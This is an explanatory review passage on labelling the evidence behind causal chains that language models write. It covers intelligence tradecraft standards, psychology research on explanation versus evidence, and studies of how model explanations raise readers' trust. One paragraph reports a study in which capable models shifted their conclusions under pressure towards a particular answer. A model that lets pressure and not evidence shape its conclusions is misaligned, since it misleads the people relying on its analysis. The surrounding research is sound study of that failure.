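# Labelling the evidence behind causal claims that language models generate

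## What a labelled consequence analysis contains

A consequence analysis is a text that sets out what would follow from an action or an event, usually through several steps. Civil servants, consultants and company planners have long written such texts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write them on request about almost any subject. Labelling a consequence analysis means attaching to each claim in it a short record of where the claim came from, what it takes for granted, how probable it is and when its effect should appear. The reason for doing so is easiest to see in a text without labels. Here is an invented paragraph of the sort that a model might write for a city official:

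> Charging cars to enter the city centre will reduce traffic. Less traffic will reduce air pollution, and children in the area will have fewer asthma attacks. They will therefore miss less school, and better attendance will raise their earnings as adults.

The paragraph contains five causal links. A causal link is a claim that a change in one thing causes a change in another, such as that less traffic reduces pollution. Links form a causal chain when the effect of one is the cause of the next. These five form a single chain from the charge through traffic, pollution, asthma and school attendance to adult earnings.

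Readers cannot tell from the prose which of the five links rest on studies. Researchers may have measured traffic before and after a charge in a real city, or the model may have written that sentence only because similar sentences are common in its training text. The wording would be the same in both cases. All the verbs are in the same confident future tense, and "because" joins asthma to school attendance as firmly as if someone had measured the effect. The paragraph also does not include when each effect would occur, although traffic could fall within a week and the children's earnings cannot change until they have grown up. A footnote after the last sentence would help little, since the reader would not know which links it supported.

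The reader lacks the provenance of each claim, meaning where it came from. A language model can take a claim from a document in its input, work it out by calculation, repeat what the user wrote, or reproduce something it learned in training. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and places them in the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval makes it possible to name a source that the reader can open. But the model can still draw on its training to add claims that the documents don't contain, without any change of style. Given two good studies, it might write the paragraph above by taking two of the links from the studies and supplying the other three itself.

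### The label record

Each of the five links therefore needs a record of its own. The record has seven fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Claim | One causal link or one factual statement, in words that make sense on their own |
| Kind | Retrieved evidence, inference, stated assumption or speculation |
| Source | The document and passage behind the claim, or else the calculation, the user or the model's training |
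| Assumptions | The propositions, taken as true without evidence, on which the claim depends |
| Likelihood | The probability that the claim is true or that the event occurs |
| Confidence | How well founded that probability is, given the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence |
| Time horizon | The period within which the effect should appear |

The most important field is kind, which has four possible values. Retrieved evidence is a claim supported by an identified source that has been fetched and is readable. An inference is a claim that the writer derives from evidence and assumptions by a step the reader can inspect. A stated assumption is a proposition that the writer accepts without evidence, declares as an assumption, and relies on for other claims. Speculation is a claim about what may happen that neither a source nor a stated derivation supports.

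These values describe what supports a claim, not whether it is true. Under these definitions, a finding that comes only from the model's training does not count as retrieved evidence, however famous it is. This may seem harsh, but until someone retrieves a document that supports the finding, the writer can use it only as a stated assumption.

Likelihood and confidence need separate fields because two estimates can give the same likelihood with different amounts of evidence behind them. One forecaster might put a candidate's chances at 50 percent after reading forty polls that split evenly, and another might give the same figure after reading none. Only the forecaster who read the polls has much evidence for that estimate. A claim also needs a time horizon, because a prediction that an effect will appear cannot be proved wrong if it gives no date by which the effect should appear.

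### Why inference needs a place of its own

Sorting claims only into those with a source and those without would misrepresent claims extrapolated from a source, though it would be simpler. Suppose a study finds that a cut in bus fares raised the number of passengers in one city by 10 percent. A model with the study in its input writes that the same cut would add 5,000 passengers a day in a second city, which now has 50,000. No source contains that figure. Readers would take it for a researcher's count if the model labelled it evidence, but if the model labelled it speculation, they would take it for a guess and might discard the study's real finding too.

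When the figure is labelled as an inference, the reader can see that it comes from multiplying the study's 10 percent by the 50,000 from the second city's records, and that it assumes passengers in both cities respond to fares in the same way. A reader who expects passengers in the second city to respond half as strongly can use 5 percent instead and get 2,500.

Readers also need to check each kind of claim differently. For evidence, they compare the claim with its source. For an inference, they check both the premises and the reasoning that connects them, because the reasoning can fail even when every premise is sound. For a stated assumption, they decide whether to accept it and consider which other claims would fail if it were false. Speculation cannot be checked yet, so they can only look for evidence or wait for it.

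A model's conclusions should also have their own label because they can change when the evidence does not. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between false findings that occur because an analyst cannot identify the truth and those that occur because the analyst lets something other than evidence shape the conclusion. In a test of fourteen models then at the frontier, those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure towards a particular answer. The result may not hold for every later model, but it is a good reason to label a capable model's conclusion separately from the document it worked from.

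Inference is harder to separate from speculation than from evidence, because a writer can turn any guess into a formally correct inference by adding a strong enough assumption. For example, if the model assumes that cheaper buses will persuade families to move to the suburbs, it can "derive" that rents in the centre will fall. Labelling that claim an inference would be accurate but of little use by itself, so the record lists the assumptions beside the label. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), researchers asked people connected with security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, what makes a good analysis report. The participants also wanted assumptions in writing, along with grounds and constraints, and links between evidence and conclusion clear enough for a third party to trace. Their answers show what such readers say they want, but not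 whether they make better decisions when they get it.

### The rule for human analysts

Intelligence agencies faced this problem with human authors long before language models. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the US analytic standards to the faulty 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress passed a reform law that made the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, responsible for the quality of their analysis. ODNI issued its first standards in 2007 and replaced them in January 2015 with the current ones, *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive was still on ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

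Under standard 3 of the nine "tradecraft standards" in Directive 203, analysts must clearly distinguish underlying intelligence information from assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgements as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement.

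Underlying information corresponds closely to retrieved evidence in the label record, assumptions to stated assumptions, and judgements to inferences. For the remaining fields, standard 1 of the directive covers the quality of sources, standard 2 covers likelihood (on a fixed scale of probability terms) and confidence, and standard 8 covers the timing of the outcome. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the source field in detail. It requires analysts to tie numbered endnotes to the main text, with a reference each time they directly cite a source, and provides for descriptions of individual sources and summaries of the whole source base.

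Speculation is the only label with no counterpart in the directive, which defines a judgement as based on information, analysis and assumptions. Standard 4 encourages analysts to imagine possible futures, but they should still address matters such as the assumptions behind each one and its likelihood. An analyst with nothing to go on would also have to get past the internal review programme that the directive requires every agency to run. A language model has no such check unless someone builds one, and it can generate the last link of a causal chain as easily as the first. A labelling scheme for models therefore has to divide what the directive treats as judgement into conclusions with a visible derivation and conclusions without one.

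Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology, so McMahon, an intelligence analyst, worked out how standard 3 would apply to a generative AI tool. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "the subject drove evasively" has mixed a conclusion into the facts. Under McMahon's approach, the tool would first give the observed behaviour, with quotation marks around any exact words from the report. It would then add that such behaviour may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like. If a later report establishes that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its finding. It can do so because it kept the conclusion separate from the observations of how the car was driven, which still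 stand.

McMahon also drafted a prompt that instructs the tool to distinguish in its answer between information in the document library, its assumptions and its judgements. He did not report testing any model against these criteria. Such a prompt relies on the model to label its own claims, and the model can write a wrong label as fluently as the claim itself.

ODNI has since begun to address AI in its rules. Its directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* defers to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance on analytic bias. A newer standard on open-source intelligence covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, according to Federal News Network. These citations matter for provenance because a model's summary is a separate source from the document it summarises.

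Experience with human analysts gives some reason for caution about written rules. The US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found that newly hired analysts at four military organisations, including US Cyber Command, went without training on the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft can also become "performative" and lose contact with the decisions it should inform. Labels on a model's output could become performative too, because software can easily fill in seven fields for every sentence, and a full record looks the same whether or not anyone has checked the entries.

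### From human analysis to AI systems

The first attempts to apply Directive 203 to machines predate current language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) proposed a product label for language-processing software, modelled on food labels. They also suggested a standard sentence for each output, with slots for the result, its probability and the sources, followed by a second sentence giving the level of confidence. This format is close to a label on a single claim, but it has no slot for assumptions or a time horizon, and no way to mark whether the sources contain the result or the system derived it.

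*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the nine tradecraft standards into a checklist for rating whole AI systems, with a score from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard. To earn a "good" on standard 3, a system that summarises documents must keep its summaries distinct from the reports behind them, for instance by stating how many reports it used and linking to them. It should also come with documents that set out the assumptions behind the choice of data and the design of the model. Those are the developers' assumptions about their product, but an official reading about the congestion charge needs the assumptions behind the step from asthma to school attendance.

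The paper illustrates the scorecard with three existing tools, as "notional" examples. A program that matches chat messages to objects tracked on surveillance video scored 1 on standard 3. A larger search and analysis platform called WATCHMAN scored 3, because analysts can mark updates to the AI's results and because the AI helps to find documents but "does not create new sources". The second reason would not apply to a language model, which composes sentences that no source contains. The score also rates a whole system, not each claim it generates. A system could deserve a 3 on average and still produce a paragraph in which one causal link out of five is a guess, and the reader could not tell from the score which one.

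Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the scorecard in an experiment with 177 professionals. They built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score high on the nine standards and the other to score low. Most participants were airport security officers who compared faces with identity photographs. In the part closer to consequence analysis, intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used a text-summarising tool to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and wrote a 250-word report on it.

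The analysts noticed the difference in design. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the high version 3.27 for distinguishing information from assumptions and judgements, against 2.25 for the low version. They also found it more credible. But analysts who used the high version did not write better reports. Independent raters compared each report with the known answer and gave users of the high version an average of 2.82, against 3.33 for users of the low one, a difference well within chance. The airport officers also showed no significant gain in accuracy, at 77 percent against 75. Only 23 analysts completed the summarising task, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The two versions also differed on all nine standards, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of separating information from judgement.

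## Why a plausible causal story is taken for evidence

One causal link in the congestion-charge paragraph runs from fewer asthma attacks to less missed school. An explanation is easy to supply, because a child who has an attack at night could sleep badly, or spend the next morning at a clinic, and miss lessons. To find out whether this does happen, and how often, someone would have to compare the attendance of children whose asthma improved with that of children whose asthma did not.

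The story about the bad night is an explanation of how a cause could produce its effect, while the attendance comparison is evidence, because its result could contradict the claim. An explanation only has to be coherent, so a language model can write one for any link without opening a document. A reader who accepts the explanation as an answer to both questions will think that the whole chain has support. By the early 1990s, psychologists had found people using explanations in place of evidence in their own arguments.

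### Kuhn's interviews

For her book *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about the causes of unemployment, school failure and prisoners' return to crime. Half had been to college or were heading there. According to Baron's (1992) review, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, once people had named a cause, the interviewer asked how they knew it was the cause. Next came the question of what evidence they would give to convince someone else, with the stress on "evidence", and later whether anyone could prove the point.

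Kuhn counted an answer as genuine evidence if it was distinct from the causal story and bore on whether the story was correct. For instance, someone who blamed school failure on uninterested parents might propose comparing the children of involved and uninvolved parents. Many people instead described how a parent's lack of interest leads a child to fail. Kuhn called this pseudoevidence, meaning a retelling or illustration of the causal story offered as proof of it.

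*Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) reports Kuhn's figures for school failure, a topic that the interviewees said they knew well. In the college-educated group, 66 percent gave genuine evidence, compared with 29 percent of the others. Familiarity with the topic did not seem to help the five teachers and five parole officers whom Kuhn added to the sample, whereas the five graduate students of philosophy she added succeeded on every question. These extra groups were tiny, but the result from the main sample is more troubling. Most people said that their evidence proved their theory, and their confidence bore no relation to the quality of what they had offered.

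At the end of the interview, people read two reports that could not show which causal theory was right. One told the story of a single person and mentioned no causes. The other described 25 prisoners or pupils, with no comparison group, and three experts each found evidence in it for a different cause. Most people thought the reports supported their own theory. Only the philosophy students consistently pointed out that the reports were useless as evidence.

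Baron admired the study but doubted that a mechanism is always pseudoevidence. His example was the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer. He argued that unless living tissue contains small particles that respond to magnets, even a statistical link between fields and cancer is probably an artefact of something else. He is right that mechanisms matter, but in his example the evidence would come from finding the particles, which is an observation. Suggesting that such particles might exist would add much less. Similarly, the story of the child's bad night makes the link between asthma and attendance more credible once someone has checked that children with asthma lose sleep and that tired children stay at home.

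### When evidence is scarce

Sarah Brem and Lance Rips suspected that Kuhn's interviewees knew what evidence was but had none available. Few people have read studies of school failure, and an interviewee might not have realised that a hypothetical study would count. In their first experiment, Brem and Rips asked 20 people with at least two years of college for their opinions on 16 issues. They then asked ten of them in writing, using Kuhn's wording, what evidence they would give. They asked the other ten to imagine having access to any information or technique they liked and to describe the ideal evidence.

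Genuine evidence made up 35 percent of the classifiable answers under Kuhn's wording and 58 percent under the ideal wording. References to authorities, which the researchers counted separately, rose from 6 to 35. Many people could therefore describe good evidence when they didn't need to have it. But even with unlimited imaginary resources, 42 percent of the classifiable answers were causal stories. People were about as satisfied with their general causal stories under the ideal wording as under Kuhn's, rating them 3.79 and 3.81 on a scale that ran to 7.

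The next two experiments tested whether people recognise good evidence when someone else supplies it. The researchers wrote eight kinds of support for each opinion, ranging from a causal story to a field study with random assignment and a statistically significant result. In one experiment, 24 undergraduates saw one kind of support for each opinion. In the other, 20 undergraduates saw all eight on one page and were encouraged to compare them.

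| Kind of support | Mean rating when seen alone | Mean rating when seen beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| General causal story | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| Causal story about a particular case | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| Field study | 4.35 | 4.66 |

A causal story scored almost as high as a randomised study when participants saw it alone, but much lower when they saw the two together. The samples were small. The second group was also told to compare, so the experiments cannot show whether the extra material or the instruction made the difference. Someone reading a model's consequence analysis is like the participants who saw the story alone, because the text gives one account of each link and no example of better support.

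In *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument* (2000), Brem and Rips reported four further experiments and again concluded that people substitute explanations for missing evidence. They also found that merely mentioning a source of data could change how participants evaluated an argument. A model can mention a source in a few words, whether or not the source supports the claim.

### A missing concept or missing data

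Kuhn (2001), in *How Do People Know?*, agreed that the preference for explanation depends on context and on the strength of the evidence, and that it disappears among highly able university students. She still held that many people have only a weak grasp of the difference between making sense of a claim and showing that it is true.

Part of her case came from a study in which she and a colleague showed four- to six-year-olds a series of pictures of a race. One runner had fancy shoes and, in the last picture, held a trophy. When asked how they knew he had won, four-year-olds often said that he had fast sneakers. They gave a reason he might win instead of citing the trophy, which showed that he had. Six-year-olds usually cited evidence such as the trophy.

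Older people did better, but not as well as one might expect. Kuhn and Mark Felton gave eighth-graders, community college students and graduate students pairs of arguments about questions such as why teenagers start smoking. In the smoking pair, both arguments were that advertisements are to blame. One was supported by an explanation, that teenagers would like to resemble a good-looking man with a cigarette, and the other by evidence, that smoking went down after a ban on television advertising. Students chose the stronger argument and then discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both. Between 11 and 76 percent of each group mentioned that the evidence described something that had really happened. At most 26 percent of any group mentioned that the explanation was only a theory or could be wrong.

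Studies of jurors also suggest that people rely on stories even when they have plenty of data. Kuhn and her students found that some jurors, despite the great deal of evidence a trial supplies, build one plausible narrative, choose the verdict that fits it and disregard testimony that does not. Other jurors consider several possibilities and pick the one with the most consistent evidence. In one of these studies, jurors reasoned in much the same way about two unrelated trials. In another, 38 percent changed their verdict after deliberating, but the quality of their reasoning did not improve.

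The two sides disagree about what readers lack. On Brem and Rips's account, readers understand the difference between an explanation and evidence, and mainly need the evidence or a sign that it is missing. Labelling a causal link "speculation" would then solve much of the problem. On Kuhn's account, some readers would see the label and still feel that a good explanation had settled the matter, because they don't regard evidence as a separate requirement. The results fit a mixture of both accounts. Many people prefer evidence to a story when they see the two together, but far fewer notice on their own when a story lacks evidence.

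Brem and Rips also partly defended the habit. People often have to decide before anyone has collected data, and a plausible mechanism can narrow the options to a manageable number. They saw a danger in forgetting which parts of the reasoning were assumptions, since those are the first parts to suspect when a prediction fails. They suggested a follow-up study of whether people keep track of which claims have support, which a label record does in writing.

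### When a cause makes the ending seem likelier

A causal story can also raise the probability people give to an outcome, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the average estimate was more than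 three times as high, although the longer scenario required an extra event. In a similar experiment, students gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

In these forecasts one event leads to another, so they bear directly on causal chains, though only very short ones. In the congestion charge example, "asthma will fall and attendance will rise" cannot be more probable than "attendance will rise", even if it reads much better. A later section applies the same arithmetic to longer chains.

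Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig developed the best-known reply, which is that people may not be estimating mathematical probability. In the most famous version of the experiment, participants read about Linda, a former student activist, and most rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". They may take "probable" to mean plausible, or "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, far fewer people make the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves seen errors fall when they asked for frequencies.

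The reply is more convincing for the Linda problem than for the forecasters. They gave numerical probabilities, and each saw only one version, so they had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". It is also hard to recast a single diplomatic crisis, or one city's traffic charge, as a count out of 100. Even if the reply is right, a reader who takes "likely" to mean "plausible" has still misread the forecast, and a fluent causal story encourages that misreading.

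A more innocent explanation for a higher estimate is that the invasion may have reminded forecasters of a route to the suspension that they would otherwise have overlooked. But then they should also raise their estimate for the suspension alone, which should still be at least as high as their estimate for the two events together.

A cause that seems too small for its effect can apparently leave people less convinced than if they had been given no cause. Brown University (2011) described five experiments on what the researchers call the weak evidence effect. In two of them, participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on winning $30 if a predicted event occurred. Some first learned of a modest reason to expect the event. When the bet was on Republicans retaking the House of Representatives, for example, the reason was an endorsement for a Republican in a close race. These participants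 gambled less often than those who had learned nothing.

Simplicity can also make an explanation more convincing. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* reports experiments in which people gave simpler explanations a higher starting probability and needed disproportionate evidence before they would prefer a more complex one. They did prefer the complex explanation when the probabilities they saw clearly favoured it. This fits Brem and Rips's view that people rely most on how good an explanation sounds when they haven't been given numbers.

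### Explanations written by models

Research on how people respond to model-written explanations has mostly used quiz and exam questions, which have a known right answer. None of the studies below asked participants to judge a chain of future consequences. They are still relevant because the participants mostly could not check the answers themselves, just as an official who reads about asthma and adult earnings cannot.

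The early evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

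In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants rated the correct one higher about 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78 percent of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations did not convey to readers.

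Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded, with 179 new participants. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Responses with no explanation gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. The longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The figure was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

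People did place less confidence in answers that expressed more doubt, trusting one that began "I am not sure" less than one that began "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates followed the model's actual accuracy more closely. Brief statements of uncertainty could therefore help readers judge an answer if they were accurate, while longer explanations had only raised readers' confidence.

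*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares kinds of explanation. Its 125 participants, all high-school graduates, judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

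The researchers split participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second saw an argument for it, which a different model had written afterwards. The third saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text that it generates before answering, and the fourth saw a summary of that trace. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
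|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four judgements in every hundred, and the results come without significance tests. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent with the one-sided argument and 41.9 percent with the trace. The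 researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the result is still the opposite of the increase their introduction reports.

More worryingly, participants said in 83 percent of cases that the one-sided argument helped them to understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning trace. R1 generated the trace while working towards its answer, but a different model wrote the tidier argument afterwards and had no part in producing the answer. Someone who shared the participants' preference would put the wrong entry in the source field of the label record.

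Participants' sense that a trace had helped them was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of answers and judged 67 percent correctly. These figures don't show that a helpful trace causes bad judgement, because participants decided which traces were helpful, and the unhelpful ones mostly accompanied wrong answers. But they resemble Kuhn's finding that confidence was unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

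People who saw arguments on both sides had the most balanced results, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Brem and Rips found something similar when they put a causal story on the same page as better evidence. Both results are from small samples, but they suggest giving readers something to compare the story with.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied explanations of forecasts, which are closer to consequence analysis than exam answers are. A statistical program forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, mainly from its use in earlier weeks, and a standard method calculated how much each input had contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 turned those contributions into short narratives, and the researchers tested whether the narratives helped raters to judge the forecasts.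 The raters were the same two language models, which stood in for non-expert readers in all 2,730 judgements.

In the first test, raters estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 41.7 percent of the time with only the figures and 39.2 percent with a narrative as well, while their confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5. Both differences could be due to chance. When raters were wrong, their mean confidence was 3.46 with the bare forecast and 3.90 with everything included. This larger rise cannot be attributed to the narrative alone, because the raters given everything also saw the input contributions and accuracy figures.

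A second test gives stronger evidence that the text raised confidence. The raters' confidence was 3.81 without a narrative and 3.95 with one, and this time the increase was statistically significant. Some raters got a narrative written about a different week, which contained no information about the forecast they were rating. Their confidence was 3.90, which was not significantly different from the result with the real narrative, though the increase over no narrative fell just short of significance. Accuracy barely changed in either case.

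The narratives did the clearest harm when the forecasts rested on false inputs. Lukassen and colleagues altered the past figures so that consumption looked low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then had new narratives written from the altered data. Raters flagged 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15 percent when they saw one. The narratives had described the false figures as if they made sense, even though a model with general knowledge of heating and seasons might have detected the problem.

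The researchers think people might be more susceptible than models to a fluent narrative, but they did not test this. The result is useful even if people respond differently, because developers often use one model to check another's output. A model that reads the explanation along with the claim may miss errors it would have caught from the figures alone.

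## How models generate chains of consequences, and how sound the links are

A chatbot asked about the congestion charge will usually write its causal chain as continuous prose. Some developers have software build the chain in stages and store each link as a separate item, so that people can label each one. The links may still be unsound. Most tests of generated chains score consequences on whether they look reasonable, and only a few compare a model's causal claims with effects that researchers have measured.

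### From a policy text to a graph

Working in layers is a familiar technique for human groups. One example is the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) tried with eleven teams. Participants start from one event and list its direct consequences as the first layer. They then list the consequences of those as a second layer, and repeat the step for a third.

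*PPCR-IM* (Song and Li, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do something similar for public policy. For each policy, an analyst fills in one spreadsheet row with a short description, optional context such as the country and the state of the economy, and the social indicators (statistics such as economic growth, employment or public debt) that the government itself highlighted.

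The software places the policy at the root of a graph and prompts the model to propose the policy's consequences, each as a short statement. It draws an arrow from the policy to each statement, then asks the model for the consequences of those statements, and so on. Users set the maximum number of layers and branches. When two statements lead to much the same consequence, the software merges the duplicates and keeps the arrows from both parents. It stops at the last layer allowed, or earlier if the model proposes nothing new.

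For the congestion charge, the first layer might contain "fewer cars enter the centre" and "more people take the bus". Both could lead to "fuel sales fall", which would appear once with two arrows pointing to it. The result is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and no path returns to where it started. Feedback is awkward to represent in such a graph. If emptier roads lead drivers to return to the centre, the model has to add the returning traffic as a new statement further down.

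In the second stage, the software goes through a fixed list of 19 indicators. For each one, it gives the model the policy, the relevant statements and the indicator's definition, and asks whether the policy could plausibly affect that indicator. If the model answers yes, it picks the statements that led to the indicator and labels the direction of the effect as increase, decrease or ambiguous.

A reader can therefore trace a predicted rise in unemployment back through the graph to the policy, which is impossible with a list of predictions. Song and Li call these connections "supporting evidence links" in their diagram of the system. But the links lead to statements that the model has just written, and the system doesn't retrieve any studies. Most of the links would count as speculation in the label record.

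### What the PPCR-IM evaluation measured

Song and Li ran the system on 1,027 policies, about three-quarters of them from the United States and Japan. Each policy had two reference lists, one of the indicators the government emphasised and one of those that expert annotators thought the policy would materially affect. For comparison, GPT 5.1 and the Chinese model Doubao predicted the affected indicators directly from the policy text, without a graph.

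| Average share of indicators flagged | PPCR-IM | GPT 5.1 | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators that the government emphasised | 90.2% | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Relevant indicators that the government overlooked | 60.3% | 35.2% | 29.1% |

The second row shows the larger gain. The graph seems to help the model produce reminders that an official might find useful, such as mentioning public debt to someone who has thought only about traffic.

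Neither measure tests whether a link is true, because both compare only lists of indicators, not the arrows between them. If the experts agree that the congestion charge will affect health spending, the system gets full credit for flagging health spending, whether its graph gets there through air pollution or an absurd route. As Song and Li define the measures, it would also get full credit for predicting that spending would rise when it actually falls. The reference lists record what governments emphasised and what annotators expected, and nobody compared them with what happened after the policies took effect.

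The measures also don't penalise false alarms. A program that flagged all 19 indicators for every policy would score 100 percent on both rows of the table without any reasoning. A third measure, which compares the system's coverage with the government's, would reward the same behaviour.

Song and Li list the government's chosen indicators among the inputs to the graph generator. If the software passes them on to the model, part of the 90.2 percent in the first row could come from copying the answers, which the two comparison models could not do because they had only the policy text.

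Song and Li write that the graph "does not establish causal validity" and that some statements were generic or weakly justified. They want experts to treat the output as a set of hypotheses, which is a reasonable use, and the evaluation suits it fairly well. In the Futures Wheel experiment, teams were likewise judged by how many second- and third-order risks they named. A long list is useful at the start of an analysis, but someone still has to check which items are right.

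### Scoring rules that reward plausibility

Some researchers have gone further and used similar scores as evidence of causal reasoning. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave eighteen models 21 prompts, two of which asked for a chain of consequences. In one, a government puts a 50 percent tariff on imported microchips, and the model has to trace the effects over two years. In the other, volcanic ash halves the sunlight over a valley where rabbits eat plants and foxes eat rabbits.

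Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored the answers out of three. It gave one point for correctly identifying the immediate effect, such as higher chip prices for manufacturers, one for "at least one plausible second-order consequence", such as more expensive electronics, and one for a plausible third-order or systemic consequence.

The rubric's examples of a third-order effect include "changes in consumer behavior". An answer that shoppers will keep their old phones for longer would earn the point, and so would an answer that they will rush to buy new ones before prices rise again, although the two imply opposite changes in phone sales over the following months. An answer could also list one sensible consequence and nine foolish ones without losing points. The volcano prompt is even easier because it describes the food chain that the model needs to reproduce.

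The large models mostly scored high on this test, often perfectly, and Pei and colleagues concluded that causal reasoning was converging among the best models. A simpler explanation is that any fluent answer gets nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4.1 marked the answers of all eighteen models, including its own. The paper went to a conference that required an AI system as a primary author, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the experimental design, analysis and drafting under human guidance.

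A benchmark with fixed answers can have the same weakness if a model wrote the answers. To build *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini generate chains of five events and treated the most likely outcome as "the assumed truth". Models then answered multiple-choice questions about long-term outcomes. GPT-4o chose the expected answer 80.6 percent of the time on simple chains, but only 32.2 percent when a sudden event interrupted the chain. The drop may well reflect a real difficulty with surprises, but the test measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so a model that gave a better answer would lose marks. Human annotators reached 92 percent on the main part of the benchmark, but they could see the causal graphs.

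*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026) takes a more promising approach, with a benchmark that ties second-order effects to sources. The benchmark tests whether a simulator flags the mechanisms by which a policy changes later conditions, for instance when people learn to game the new rules. Sources let readers check that a mechanism has operated somewhere, but flagging a mechanism is still easier than predicting whether it will operate in the case being simulated.

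### Filling in the steps between a cause and an effect

PPCR-IM works forwards from a policy, with no end point specified. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, gave models a cause and an effect and asked for the steps between them. They took 276 such pairs from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X, made by both believers and sceptics. Given "climate change" and "flooding", for example, a model might supply "excessive rainfall" as the intermediate step.

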